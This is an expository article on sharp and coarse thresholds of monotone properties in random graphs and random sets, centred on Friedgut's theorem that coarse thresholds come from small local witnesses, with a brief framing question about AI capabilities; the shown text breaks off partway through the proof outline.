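# Friedgut's theorem on coarse thresholds, and whether any AI capabilities are local

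## What is a threshold, and when is it sharp or coarse?

A random structure is a large object assembled by chance, such as a network whose links appear independently of one another or a logical formula with randomly chosen clauses. Many properties of these structures have a threshold, a density of links or clauses below which the property almost never holds and above which it almost always does. The threshold is called sharp if this change is abrupt and coarse if it is gradual. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi founded the study of these thresholds around 1960. In 1999, Ehud Friedgut proved that in random graphs a threshold is coarse only when small local patterns nearly determine whether the property holds. If an AI capability depended on a handful of small ingredients in the same way, it would presumably arrive gradually as systems grow, but it is far from obvious which capabilities, if any,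 are like that.

### Random graphs and random sets

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and a set of edges, each joining two vertices. The standard random graph, G(n,p), has n labelled vertices, and each of the N = n(n−1)/2 possible edges is present with probability p, independently of the others. A particular graph with m edges therefore has probability p^m·(1−p)^(N−m). If there are four vertices and p = 1/3, any given graph with four of the six possible edges has probability (1/3)⁴(2/3)², or about half a percent.

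Gilbert (1959) introduced this model in *Random Graphs*. In *On the evolution of random graphs*, Erdős and Rényi (1960) worked mostly with a closely related model, which fixes the number of edges and makes every graph with that many edges equally likely. The two models behave alike for our purposes if p equals the number of edges divided by N.

All of this applies beyond graphs. The general setting is any finite set of N elements, each kept independently with probability p. The elements may be the edges of a graph, the clauses of a formula, the sites of a lattice or the voters in an election (where "kept" means voting for one of two candidates). *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) surveys examples from all these fields.

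A property is then any condition that a subset may or may not meet, and μ_p(A) is the probability that the random subset has property A. The theory concerns monotone properties, which adding elements never destroys. Containing a triangle is monotone, because adding edges to a graph doesn't remove a triangle. Getting at least N/3 heads in N coin tosses is also monotone. Getting an odd number of heads is not, because one more head makes the number even. Adding elements can destroy some properties but never create them. One example is planarity, which a graph has if it can be drawn on paper without crossing edges. The theory covers these properties through their negations, which are monotone.

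Unless the property A always holds or never holds, μ_p(A) is a polynomial in p that increases strictly from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. So there is exactly one value of p at which μ_p(A) = 1/2, called the critical probability, p_c.

### The window and its yardstick

The threshold window is the range of p over which the probability of the property rises from some small ε to 1−ε, for instance from 10% to 90%. Whether the window is narrow has to be judged relative to p_c, which Friedgut, Kahn and Shikhelman (2013) call "the correct yardstick" in *Thresholds and expectation-thresholds of monotone properties with small minterms*. In most of the interesting examples, p_c tends to zero as the structure grows, so the window's absolute width also tends to zero, whatever the property.

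A threshold is sharp if, for every ε, the width of the window divided by p_c tends to zero as the structure grows. It is coarse if the width stays at least a fixed fraction of p_c. When the threshold is sharp and the structure is large enough, the property is almost certain at a density 1% above p_c and almost impossible at 1% below, and the same holds for any other fixed percentage. Both terms describe a family of ever larger structures, so it makes no sense to ask whether the window of a single finite graph is sharp.

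Coin tosses give an example of each. Suppose N coins each land heads with probability p. The probability of at least N/3 heads rises from near 0 to near 1 in an interval around p = 1/3 whose width is of order 1/√N, so the threshold is sharp. The probability that the first coin lands heads is p, so it rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from 0.1 to 0.9. Adding more coins doesn't narrow that range, so the threshold is coarse.

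As the structure grows, the curve of the probability against the ratio p/p_c steepens into a vertical step at 1 if the threshold is sharp, but keeps a slope if it is coarse. Erdős and Rényi described this in 1960 and called the limiting curve, where one exists, the threshold distribution function.

### How wide a window can be

Bollobás and Thomason (1987) proved in *Threshold functions* that every non-trivial monotone property has a threshold, meaning that its probability tends to 0 when p/p_c tends to 0, and to 1 when p/p_c tends to infinity. Even a coarse window therefore spans only a bounded factor in p. The result requires no symmetry and holds whatever the elements are.

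Bollobás and Thomason worked with random subsets of a fixed size and relied on the Kruskal–Katona theorem, a result about how few smaller sets can lie inside a given family of sets. Perkins sketches a later, much shorter proof, and Markbreit (2026) writes it out in full in the lecture notes *Percolation on Finite Graphs*.

Suppose the property has probability ε at density p. Draw K independent copies of the random set, each at density p, and superimpose them. An element is absent from the union only if it is absent from all K copies, so it is present with probability 1−(1−p)^K, which is at most Kp. The union is therefore an ordinary random set of density no greater than Kp. If even one of the copies has the property, the union has it too, by monotonicity. The chance that all K copies lack it is (1−ε)^K. So, as long as Kp is at most 1,

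μ_{Kp}(A) ≥ 1 − (1−ε)^K.

Applied from p_c, where ε is 1/2, the inequality shows that the probability at K·p_c is at least 1−2^(−K). At five times the critical probability, that is about 97%. Applied from p_c/K up to p_c, it shows that the probability at p_c/K is at most 1−2^(−1/K), or roughly 0.69/K. At a tenth of p_c, the probability is therefore below 7%.

Neither bound can be improved in general. The property that at least one of N coins lands heads shows this. For large N, its probability at density r·p_c is very nearly 1−2^(−r), which matches the bound above p_c when r = K and the bound below p_c when r = 1/K.

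So even a coarse window spans only a constant factor of p, and the constant depends only on ε. For example, multiplying p by 22 is always enough to raise the probability from 10% to 90%, because 0.9²² is less than 0.1. The threshold is sharp if the ratio between the two ends of the window tends to 1, and coarse otherwise.

### Triangles and connectivity

Two properties of G(n,p) serve as the standard examples, and for both of them the limiting probability has an exact formula.

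A random graph on n vertices has about n³/6 sets of three vertices, and each set forms a triangle with probability p³, so the expected number of triangles is about n³p³/6. If p = c/n for some constant c, this equals c³/6 however large n is. When p is much smaller than 1/n, the expected number goes to zero, and a triangle is unlikely. When p is much larger, the expected number goes to infinity, and a variance calculation shows that at least one triangle is almost certain.

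At p = c/n itself, two triangles hardly ever share an edge. The expected number of pairs that do is of order n⁴p⁵, which is c⁵/n. The triangles behave like independent rare events, and their number approaches a Poisson distribution, the standard law for counts of such events, under which the chance of seeing none is e raised to minus the mean. Hence

probability that G(n, c/n) contains a triangle → 1 − exp(−c³/6).

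Erdős and Rényi proved the corresponding statement for cycles of every length. In a random graph with about a·n edges, the number of cycles of length k has a limiting Poisson distribution with mean (2a)^k/(2k). Since a·n edges correspond to p = 2a/n, we have c = 2a, and the case k = 3 gives the mean c³/6.

The formula puts the critical probability p_c near 1.61/n. The chance of a triangle is about 15% at p = 1/n, 74% at 2/n and 99% at 3/n. In terms of the ratio r = p/p_c, the limiting chance is 1−2^(−r³). This does not depend on n, so the chance rises along the same gradual curve for a graph on a billion vertices as for one on ten thousand.

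A graph is connected if one can travel along its edges from any vertex to any other. The most obvious obstacle is an isolated vertex, one with no edges. A given vertex is isolated with probability (1−p)^(n−1), or about e^(−pn), so the expected number of isolated vertices is about n·e^(−pn). Setting p = (ln n + c)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm and c is now any real constant, makes this e^(−c). The count is again Poisson in the limit, so the chance that no vertex is isolated tends to exp(−e^(−c)).

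Having no isolated vertex does not by itself make a graph connected; two separate triangles are a counterexample. Near this density, though, the difference is negligible. Imagine the edges arriving one at a time in random order. By a theorem that Perkins credits to Erdős and Rényi, the edge that reaches the last isolated vertex also connects the whole graph, with probability tending to 1. Therefore

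probability that G(n, (ln n + c)/n) is connected → exp(−e^(−c)).

The chance is about 7% at c = −1 and 95% at c = 3, and p_c is close to (ln n + 0.37)/n.

The two windows are about equally wide in p, each some constant times 1/n, but the critical probability p_c is a constant over n for triangles and about ln n over n for connectivity. Relative to p_c, the triangle window stays the same width as n grows, while the connectivity window shrinks like 1/ln n. The triangle threshold is therefore coarse and the connectivity threshold is sharp, although it sharpens slowly, since ln n is only about 14 for a million vertices.

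The difference comes from how the expected counts change with p. A triangle depends on three edges, so raising p by 10% multiplies the expected number of triangles by 1.1³, an increase of about a third, at every n. A vertex is isolated only if all n−1 of its possible edges are absent, so the effect of changing p compounds across all of them. Near the connectivity threshold, a 10% increase in p divides the expected number of isolated vertices by roughly n^0.1, a factor that grows without limit. The expected number is about n^0.1 at p = 0.9·ln n/n and about n^(−0.1) at p = 1.1·ln n/n.

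The two properties also differ in their witnesses. A witness is a minimal set of elements whose presence alone guarantees the property. A witness for "contains a triangle" has three edges for every n, while a witness for connectivity is a tree that reaches all n vertices and so has n−1 edges. Friedgut's theorem generalizes this difference.

### The relative slope

The window describes the whole rise from unlikely to likely, but proofs are often easier with a measure of how abrupt the rise is at a single value of p. The relative slope, p·dμ_p(A)/dp, is the slope of the curve when the probability is plotted against ln p. Where the relative slope is 2, a 1% increase in p adds about two percentage points to the probability. Liu and Meng (2026) call it the relative boundary in *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation*.

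The probability rises by 0.8 across the window, from 10% to 90%. The relative slope there, averaged over ln p, is therefore 0.8 divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the window's upper end to its lower end. For a sharp threshold, that ratio tends to 1, so its logarithm tends to 0 and the average relative slope tends to infinity. For a coarse threshold, the average stays below some fixed bound, so the relative slope is also below that bound somewhere in the window.

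Margulis and Russo showed that the plain derivative dμ_p(A)/dp equals the total influence of the property, which is the expected number of elements that would each flip the outcome if switched on its own between present and absent. Friedgut and colleagues use an equivalent version, in which the relative slope is the expected number of pivotal elements, meaning elements present in the random set whose removal would destroy the property.

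This makes the relative slope easy to work out in the two examples. If the graph contains exactly one triangle, its three edges are pivotal. If it contains two or more triangles with no shared edge, removing one edge can't destroy them all, so no edge is pivotal. The number of triangles approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = c³/6, so the probability of exactly one triangle tends to m·e^(−m), and the relative slope tends to 3m·e^(−m). This limit is at most 3/e, about 1.1, at any density.

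In a connected graph, an edge is pivotal if removing it disconnects the graph. Near the threshold, almost all pivotal edges lead to a vertex that has no other edge, and the graph has about e^(−c)·ln n such vertices. At p_c the relative slope is about 0.35·ln n, which grows without bound as n increases.

Papers normalise influence differently, and the difference is large when p is small. In *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (2018), the influence of an element is the probability that flipping it changes the outcome, and the sum over all elements is exactly dμ_p(A)/dp. *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (Hatami, 2010) instead uses the probability that redrawing the element at random changes the outcome, and Liu and Meng follow that convention. A redrawn element differs from the old one with probability 2p(1−p), so their total influence is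 2p(1−p)·dμ_p(A)/dp, or about twice the relative slope when p is small. For triangles at p = c/n, total influence stays bounded under the redrawing convention but grows in proportion to n under the flipping convention.

A threshold can be coarse even if the slope is steep at one value of p. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) includes an exercise on finding an example. One is the property that the first coin lands heads and at least half of all the coins do too. As p passes 1/2, the probability of this property jumps from near 0 to about 1/2, and the relative slope there grows with the number of coins. Above 1/2, the property depends almost entirely on the first coin, so its probability is close to p and reaches 90% only when p is about 0.9, which makes the threshold coarse. A coarse threshold therefore guarantees a bounded relative slope somewhere in the window, but not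 everywhere in it.

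## Does symmetry make every threshold sharp?

Friedgut and Kalai proved a conjecture of Nathan Linial in *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold* (1996). Their theorem applies to containing a triangle, which is a monotone graph property with a coarse threshold. The two results are consistent because they measure the window differently. The 1996 theorem bounds the additive width, the distance in p between the window's two ends, and doesn't compare that distance with p_c.

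A random graph on a million vertices has a 10% probability of containing a triangle when the edge probability p is about 0.86 millionths, and a 90% probability when p is about 2.4 millionths. The additive width is about 1.5 millionths, so the curve looks like a vertical jump on a plot of p from 0 to 1. But the second value of p is 2.8 times the first, however many vertices the graph has.

Mathematicians still use "sharp" in both senses. Kalai and Lifshitz (2025), in *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals*, call a threshold sharp if its additive width tends to zero. Kalai and Safra, in *Threshold Phenomena and Influences*, require the width to be negligible compared with the smaller of p_c and 1−p_c. The two definitions agree for properties with p_c near 1/2, the case Kalai and Lifshitz have in mind. When p_c tends to zero, the Bollobás–Thomason bound already makes every threshold additively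 sharp. Below, "sharp" on its own keeps its relative meaning.

### The theorem and its proof

A property is symmetric if some group of permutations leaves it unchanged and can move any element to any other. Every graph property is symmetric, because relabelling the vertices leaves the property unchanged and can move any edge to any other.

Friedgut and Kalai's theorem covers every symmetric monotone property of N elements. If the property has probability greater than ε at density p, then it has probability greater than 1−ε at density

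q = p + c·log(1/2ε)/log N,

where c is an absolute constant, the same for every property and every N. For graphs, N is about n²/2, so log N is about 2·log n, and the window is at most of order 1/log n.

Lepsveridze and Lin (2025) give the short proof in *Optimal Thresholds for Monotone Non-Boolean Functions*. The proof bounds the slope dμ_p(A)/dp from below using the Margulis–Russo formula, which states that the slope equals the sum of all N influences. An element's influence is the probability that flipping it changes the outcome.

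Symmetry makes the influences equal. For any two elements i and j, some permutation in the group carries i to j. This permutation leaves the property unchanged, and the probabilities too, because every element is present with the same probability p. So i and j are equally likely to be decisive.

The next ingredient is a theorem about arbitrary properties, with no symmetry assumed. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved it in 1988 for p = 1/2, and Bourgain, Kahn and colleagues (1992), in *The influence of variables in product spaces*, extended it to all product spaces, which include every p. At least one element has influence no smaller than

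c·μ_p(A)·(1−μ_p(A))·log N/N.

The factor log N is the hard part. Without it, the statement would follow from a simple bound on the average influence.

At p = 1/2, the Fourier expansion shows where the logarithm comes from. Let f be 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't. The expansion writes f as a weighted sum of parity functions, one for each set S of elements. The function for S is +1 when an even number of the elements of S are present and −1 when an odd number are. The squared weights on non-empty sets add up to the variance, μ(1−μ), and the total influence is four times the sum of each squared weight multiplied by the size of its set. The total influence is therefore large if most of the squared weight lies on large sets.

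Suppose that no influence exceeds 1/√N, since otherwise there is nothing to prove. Each element is then rarely decisive. The hypercontractive inequality shows that the expansion of a rare event has very little squared weight on small sets. Applying this to all N events of the form "element i is decisive" shows that most of the squared weight of f is on sets of at least order log N elements. The total influence is then at least of order μ(1−μ)·log N, and some element has at least the average influence.

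Returning to a symmetric property, all the influences equal the largest one. Their sum is N times as large, so

dμ_p(A)/dp ≥ c·log N·μ_p(A)·(1−μ_p(A)).

It remains to integrate. Dividing by μ(1−μ) turns the left side into the derivative of ln(μ/(1−μ)), the logarithm of the odds. The log-odds therefore rise at a rate of at least c·log N. Between probability ε and probability 1−ε they rise by 2·ln((1−ε)/ε), so the window is no wider than

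2·ln((1−ε)/ε)/(c·log N).

For the window from 10% to 90%, the numerator is about 4.4. The logarithm ln((1−ε)/ε) is between one and two times ln(1/(2ε)), so this is the theorem with a different constant.

For triangles, the theorem holds but gives a very weak bound. If the constant in the original statement were 1, the theorem would allow a window about 0.06 wide on a million vertices, roughly 40,000 times the actual width.

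The 1/log N bound also extends to elections with several candidates. In the model, each voter independently picks a candidate according to fixed probabilities, and a monotone rule that treats the voters symmetrically determines the winner. Lepsveridze and Lin proved that some candidate's chance of winning lies between ε and 1−ε for only a fraction of order 1/log N of the possible choices of those probabilities. Kalai and Elchanan Mossel had earlier proved a bound larger by a factor of log log N.

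### When symmetry gives relative sharpness

The argument so far treats all densities alike. Michel Talagrand proved an inequality in 1994 that does better when p is small. Bourgain and Kalai (1998), in *Threshold Intervals under Group Symmetries*, state it in terms of γ, the largest probability that any one element is both present and decisive. For small p, the slope is at least a constant times

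μ(1−μ)·log(1/γ)/(p·log(1/p)).

For a symmetric property, γ is the same for every element, and N·γ is the relative slope. If the relative slope exceeds √N, the curve is already far steeper than we need. If it doesn't, γ is at most 1/√N, so log(1/γ) is at least half of log N. Either way, for some constant c,

p·dμ_p(A)/dp ≥ c·μ(1−μ)·log N/log(1/p).

Integrating as before, but over ln p, gives a window of width at most of order

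p·log(1/p)·log(1/ε)/log N.

Dividing by p gives the relative width, which for a fixed ε is at most of order log(1/p)/log N. The threshold is sharp whenever this ratio tends to zero. *Between the Semi-Random Process and G(n,p)* (2026) writes the condition as p_c = n^(−o(1)), meaning that p_c shrinks more slowly than any fixed negative power of n. A constant p_c satisfies this condition, as do 1/log n and 1/(log n)¹⁰⁰.

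If p_c is N^(−a) for some fixed a > 0, the ratio is a, so the bound is a constant times p_c. Bollobás and Thomason had already proved a bound of this form without assuming symmetry. The critical probabilities for containing a triangle and for being connected are both roughly N^(−1/2), so the bound is essentially the same for both, although the triangle threshold is coarse and the connectivity threshold is sharp.

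Even full symmetry doesn't guarantee a sharp threshold. Every permutation of the elements preserves the property that at least one element is present, yet its threshold is coarse, and the upper end of the window is about 22 times the lower end.

### What goes wrong without symmetry

The property that the first element is present, like the first coin landing heads, is called a dictator, after an election in which one voter decides. Its threshold is coarse. The 1992 theorem still applies, and the first element has a large influence of 1. But every other influence is 0, so the total influence is 1 instead of growing like log N. Kalai and Safra note that, at p = 1/2, every property with probability 1/2 has a total influence of at least 1, and that only dictators and their negations have a total influence of exactly 1.

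A dictator can't be a graph property, because a property like "vertices 1 and 2 are joined" depends on the labels. The closest label-independent property is "some two vertices are joined", which has a tiny threshold window near p = 0.

Symmetry is a convenient way to keep every influence small, but it isn't the only one. According to *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics*, if every influence is below some δ, the slope is at least of order log(1/δ)·μ(1−μ), with a constant that depends on p. Kalai and Lifshitz need even less. They use an element's Shapley value, a measure of voting power that equals the element's influence averaged over all p from 0 to 1. The Shapley values of all the elements add up to 1. A dictator has the whole of it, while under symmetry each element has 1/N. If no element's value exceeds t, the window is at most a constant times

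log(1/ε)/log(1/t).

When t = 1/N, this is the Friedgut–Kalai bound again. Kalai showed in 2004 that, for properties with p_c = 1/2, the additive width tends to zero if and only if the largest Shapley value does.

One of their examples shows why averaging over p matters. Suppose N voters choose between two candidates by majority, but the first voter acts as judge and decides alone if the margin is below N^(2/3). At p = 1/2, the margin is typically of order √N, so the judge almost always decides and has influence close to 1. With a million voters, the cutoff is 10,000, and the expected margin exceeds it once p is more than 0.005 from 1/2. Beyond that, the judge's influence soon becomes negligible. The judge's Shapley value is only of order N^(−1/3), and the threshold window is narrow even though the judge almost always decides at p = 1/2.

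### Tribes and cliques

For symmetric properties in general, 1/log N is the best possible order. The standard example is the tribes property, which Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial introduced in the 1980s. It divides the elements into equal blocks, called tribes, and holds if every element of at least one tribe is present. It is symmetric because one can permute the tribes and the members within each tribe. A tribe size a little under log₂N puts p_c near 1/2.

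With a million elements in 62,500 tribes of 16, the probability that at least one tribe is complete rises from 10% to 90% between p ≈ 0.436 and p ≈ 0.528. For a simple majority of a million voters, the same rise happens in a window about 0.0013 wide, which is about seventy times narrower. The tribes window is wide because each tribe is small, so raising p by 1% multiplies the expected number of complete tribes by only 1.01¹⁶, or about 1.17. As N grows, the tribe size grows like log N and the window shrinks like 1/log N, so the threshold is sharp, but barely.

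Tribes is not a graph property. Graph properties whose critical probability p_c stays near 1/2 have narrower windows than tribes, and the widest known ones come from cliques, sets of vertices that are all joined to one another. In a graph on a million vertices, the property "contains a clique of 33 vertices" has p_c near 0.495. A clique of that size has 528 edges, so raising p by 0.1% multiplies the expected number of such cliques by about 1.7. The number of cliques is approximately Poisson, so the probability of having at least one rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from about 0.4933 to 0.4962. A tribes property with as many elements as this graph has possible edges would have a window about sixteen times as wide.

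For p_c to stay near 1/2 as n grows, the clique must have on the order of log n vertices, and hence on the order of log² n edges. The window then has width of order 1/log² n. Friedgut and Kalai conjectured that no monotone graph property has a window of larger order.

### How close the conjecture is

Bourgain and Kalai came very close to proving it. They showed that, for every τ > 0, the window of a monotone graph property has width at most C_τ/(log n)^(2−τ) for some constant C_τ. The result requires that p shrink no faster than a fixed power of 1/log n, so it doesn't apply to triangles or connectivity.

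Bourgain and Kalai measure how much symmetry a property has by counting copies. For a set of t elements, they count the different sets to which the group can carry it. A single tribe has few copies, one for each tribe. A set of t edges has many more, because even a clique, the most compact arrangement, touches about √(2t) vertices, and these can go almost anywhere in the graph. They proved that the more copies every small set has, the narrower the window must be.

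The same count gives different exponents for other structures. In a hypergraph where each edge joins r vertices, the largest possible window is close to 1/(log N)^(r/(r−1)), so the exponent is 2 for graphs (r = 2), 3/2 for r = 3 and 4/3 for r = 4. If the group contains every permutation of the elements, the window is at most of order 1/√N, as for majority. Bourgain and Kalai found that much wider windows occur for other groups that don't preserve any division of the elements into blocks. Except for the group of all permutations and the group of all even permutations, every such group has some property with a window of at least order 1/log² N.

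*Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* (Kelman, Kindler and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler argument and a stronger bound at p = 1/2. Let K be the total influence divided by the variance. The paper proves that some non-empty set S, with size s at most a constant times K, has a squared weight in the Fourier expansion described above of at least 2^(−C·s·log(1+K)) times the variance, for a constant C.

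By symmetry, every copy of S has the same weight. The squared weights can't add up to more than the variance, so S has at most 2^(C·s·log(1+K)) copies. But a set of s edges in a graph on n vertices has at least about 2^(½·√s·log n) copies. Comparing the exponents shows that √s is at least of order log n/log(1+K). Since K is at least of order s, the total influence of a graph property with probability near 1/2 is at least of order

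log² n/(log log n)².

The clique example shows that nothing better than log² n is possible, so only the factor of (log log n)² is in doubt at this density. That factor comes from the log(1+K) term in the exponent, without which the same comparison would give log² n.

Kelman and colleagues point out that removing a similar logarithm from one of their other bounds would essentially settle the Fourier entropy–influence conjecture, a broader conjecture that Friedgut and Kalai also made in 1996. If f takes the values +1 and −1, its squared Fourier weights add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over sets of elements. The conjecture is that the Shannon entropy of this distribution, which measures how spread out it is, is at most a constant times the total influence.

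*Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* (Paraashar and Saurabh, November 2026) describes this conjecture as still open and notes that a proof would strengthen sharp-threshold estimates. Mathematicians have proved it for special classes of functions, including those that depend only on how many elements are present. A 2026 preprint by Shmalo adds linear threshold functions, which are weighted majority votes. No proof of the 1/log² n bound for all graph properties appears to have been published.

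*Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* (2026) applies Bourgain and Kalai's theorem to an error-correcting code with 2ⁿ positions, where n is no longer the number of vertices. The property is that the erased positions make one particular symbol impossible to recover. The Friedgut–Kalai argument would give a slope of order n near the critical erasure rate, since n is proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. The code has enough symmetry for Bourgain and Kalai's theorem to raise this to order n·ln n.

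## What does Friedgut's theorem say about coarse thresholds?

Symmetry alone cannot explain why the threshold for containing a triangle is coarse while the threshold for connectivity is sharp. Ehud Friedgut found the reason in his doctoral thesis, written under Gil Kalai. Friedgut (1999), in *Sharp thresholds of graph properties, and the k-sat problem*, proved that a monotone graph property has a coarse threshold only if it is nearly the same as containing at least one graph from a short list of small graphs.

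### Small witnesses, up to a small error

The main result, Theorem 1.1, concerns one value of p at a time. Let A be a monotone property of graphs on n vertices whose relative slope at p is at most c:

p·dμ_p(A)/dp ≤ c.

Then for every ε > 0 there is a monotone graph property B, with no witness of more than k edges, such that

μ_p(A△B) ≤ ε.

μ_p(A△B) is the probability that the random graph has exactly one of the properties A and B. The bound k depends only on c and ε. If k could grow with n, the theorem would be trivial, because no graph on n vertices has more than N edges, so we could take k = N and B = A.

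Every coarse threshold has such a density somewhere in its window, with the same c for every n. So if ε is 1%, for example, the same k works for a thousand vertices and for a billion.

Only finitely many graphs have at most k edges, if we ignore labels and isolated vertices. For k = 3 there are eight, including the single edge, the triangle and the star with three arms. So having property B means containing at least one graph from a finite list, and Perkins restates the theorem this way.

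The list limits the shapes of the witnesses but not their locations. On a million vertices, the property "contains a triangle" has about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ possible witnesses, all of the same shape. No small fixed set of edges determines whether the property holds, because the triangle could be anywhere. The property is local in the sense that whenever it holds, three edges are enough to prove it.

The word "approximated" in Friedgut's statement is necessary because the theorem would be false if it required exact agreement with a property with small witnesses. One counterexample is the property "contains a triangle and has at least log n edges". Each of its witnesses has at least log n edges, so no fixed k bounds them all. Yet it has the same coarse threshold as containing a triangle, because the extra condition makes no practical difference near the threshold. On a million vertices, at the critical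 probability for triangles, the random graph has about 800,000 edges on average, while log n is about 14. The chance of having fewer than 14 edges is below e^(−800,000).

### A small graph that nearly settles the question

Theorem 1.2 singles out one graph. Suppose again that the relative slope at p is at most c, and that the probability of A at p is not close to 0 or 1. Then for every ε > 0 there is a graph H with a bounded number of edges such that

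μ_p(A | a particular copy of H is present) ≥ 1 − ε.

H is also balanced, meaning that no subgraph of H has more edges per vertex than H itself. The expected number of copies of H in the random graph lies between two positive bounds. None of these bounds depends on n.

A booster is a small set of elements whose presence substantially raises the probability of the property, though not necessarily to 1. H is an extreme case of a booster. For "contains a triangle", H can be a triangle, and the conditional probability is exactly 1. For "contains a triangle and has at least log n edges", H can still be a triangle, but the conditional probability is only very close to 1.

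Apart from the balance and the expected number of copies, this follows from Theorem 1.1 by a short argument. Suppose A has probability 1/2 and disagrees with B at most 1% of the time, so that B has probability at least 0.49. List the witnesses for B in a fixed order and, whenever B holds, note the first one present. If that is W, then each earlier witness is missing at least one edge. By Harris's inequality, a standard result about monotone events, A is therefore at least as likely to fail when W comes first as when we know only that W is present.

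Suppose every witness left A with more than a 2.1% chance of failing. Then A would fail in more than 2.1% of the cases where B holds, and A and B would disagree with probability above 0.021 × 0.49, which is more than 1%. That contradicts the assumption, so some witness raises the probability of A to at least 97.9%.

### Why the graph has to be balanced

The expected number of copies of a graph can be very misleading when the graph is not balanced. Friedgut and colleagues illustrate this with a graph they call "K₄ with a tail". K₄ is four vertices, all joined to one another, so it has six edges, or 1.5 per vertex. The tail is one more edge leading to a fifth vertex, which makes seven edges on five vertices, or 1.4 per vertex. The whole graph is not balanced because it has fewer edges per vertex than the K₄ it contains.

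In a random graph with a million vertices and p = n^(−2/3), which is one in ten thousand, the expected number of copies of K₄ is 1/24, and the chance that the graph contains one is about 4%. Each vertex has about 100 neighbours, so any K₄ has around 400 tails. The expected number of copies of K₄ with a tail is therefore about 17, although about 96% of the time there are none.

Containing K₄ with a tail is thus almost the same property as containing K₄, and Friedgut and colleagues call the tail "a red herring". The threshold at which a graph appears depends only on its densest part.

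For a balanced graph, if the expected number of copies stays between two positive constants, the chance that at least one copy appears stays bounded away from 0 and 1.

### A particular copy and some copy

The condition in Theorem 1.2 is that a particular copy of H is present, for example a triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3. Conditioning instead on the graph having a triangle somewhere can give a different probability.

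Suppose the edge density gives a random graph a 50% chance of containing at least one triangle, and consider the property "contains at least two triangles". If we put a triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3 and leave all the other edges to chance, the property has probability 50%, because the rest of the graph still has its usual chance of containing a triangle. But if we learn only that the graph has a triangle somewhere, the chance that it has a second is about 31%.

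Fixing a particular copy is easier to work with, because the remaining edges stay independent. The bound on the expected number of copies then gives a conclusion about the random graph with nothing fixed in advance. For each possible copy of H, the probability that it is present and A fails is at most ε times the probability that it is present. Adding this up over all possible copies,

probability that some copy of H appears and A fails ≤ ε × (expected number of copies of H).

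Since the expected number is bounded, a small enough ε makes the right side negligible. Since H is balanced, the probability that a copy of it appears is bounded away from zero. So the theorem identifies one shape that is present in a non-negligible share of the cases where A holds, and A almost always holds when that shape is present.

No such graph exists for connectivity. At its critical probability, a random graph on a million vertices has 0.69 isolated vertices on average. Any particular graph with 1,000 edges touches at most 2,000 vertices, so adding it lowers that average by at most 0.2% and raises the probability of being connected from 50% to about 50.07%.

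### Rational powers of n

Theorem 1.4 turns this into a statement about where coarse thresholds can occur. Suppose the graph H from Theorem 1.2 has v vertices and e edges. The expected number of copies of H is about n^v·p^e, divided by a constant that accounts for the symmetries of H. If this lies between two positive bounds, then p lies between two constant multiples of

n^(−v/e).

By the theorem of Bollobás and Thomason, p_c is within a constant factor of every other density in the window, so it is also within a constant factor of n^(-v/e). Because H has bounded size, v/e can take only finitely many values. A monotone graph property with a coarse threshold therefore has a critical probability within constant factors of a rational power of n.

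For containing a single edge, the power is n^(−2). For two edges that share a vertex it is n^(−3/2), for a cycle of any fixed length it is n^(−1), and for K₄ it is n^(−2/3). If the property changes with n, the power may change too, but it can take only finitely many values. For example, the property of containing a triangle when n is even and K₄ when n is odd has a critical probability that alternates between order n^(−1) and order n^(−2/3).

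This implies that connectivity has a sharp threshold. The critical probability for connectivity, p_c = (ln n + 0.37)/n, is too large to be a constant multiple of 1/n, because ln n grows without limit, and too small to be a constant multiple of n^(−r) for any r below 1. The argument uses only the location of p_c, so it also applies to containing a Hamiltonian cycle (a cycle that visits every vertex once), because the critical probability for that property is also close to ln n/n.

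The bound on the size of H matters because every number is close to some rational. On a million vertices, ln n/n is about n^(−0.81), and 0.81 is rational. On 10¹⁰⁰ vertices it is about n^(−0.976). The exponent approaches −1 as n grows, and no finite list of exponents can match ln n/n to within a constant factor for all n.

A threshold can be sharp even when its critical probability is of the order of a rational power of n. A graph is q-colourable if one can colour its vertices with q colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. For q ≥ 3, a random graph stops being q-colourable at a density of order 1/n, the same order at which triangles appear. But Achlioptas and Friedgut used the 1999 theorem to prove that the colourability threshold is sharp, as Perkins recounts.

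### Small witnesses make a threshold coarse

Conversely, if every witness for a property has at most k elements, its threshold is coarse. This was well known for the property of containing a fixed graph, but the usual proofs depend on the symmetry of graphs. Friedgut and colleagues proved it for every monotone property, using a short argument they credit to Oliver Riordan.

Recall that the relative slope is the expected number of pivotal elements, those whose removal from the random set would destroy the property. Suppose the property holds, and choose any witness inside the random set. Removing an element outside that witness leaves the witness intact, so the property survives. Every pivotal element must therefore belong to the witness, and there are at most k of them. When the property fails there are none. Hence

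p·dμ_p(A)/dp ≤ k·μ_p(A) ≤ k.

This holds at every p, so p must grow by some fixed factor before the probability can cross the window. Finding how large that factor must be requires a more careful use of the same inequality.

This may not extend to properties that only resemble one with small witnesses, because agreement at a single density isn't enough to bound the relative slope there. Suppose we fix p at the critical value for triangles and consider the property "contains a triangle and has at least K edges", where K is three standard deviations below the expected number of edges at that p. This property differs from "contains a triangle" less than 0.1% of the time. But a slight reduction in p brings the typical number of edges below K, which adds a term to the relative slope that grows like the square root of the number of edges. The term is about 2 on a million vertices and about 63 on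 a billion.

If the two properties agree closely throughout the window, their probabilities never differ by more than ε there. So if one probability rises gradually across the window, the other does too.

### The proof in outline

Friedgut (2022) sketches his proof in *KKL's influence on me*, a retrospective on the work that grew out of the 1988 theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial. The proof begins with a version of the Fourier expansion adapted to small p.

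In place of the +1 or −1 that makes up the parity functions at p = 1/2, each edge contributes a number r:

r = √((1−p)/p) if the edge is present, and r = −√(p/(1−p)) if it is absent.

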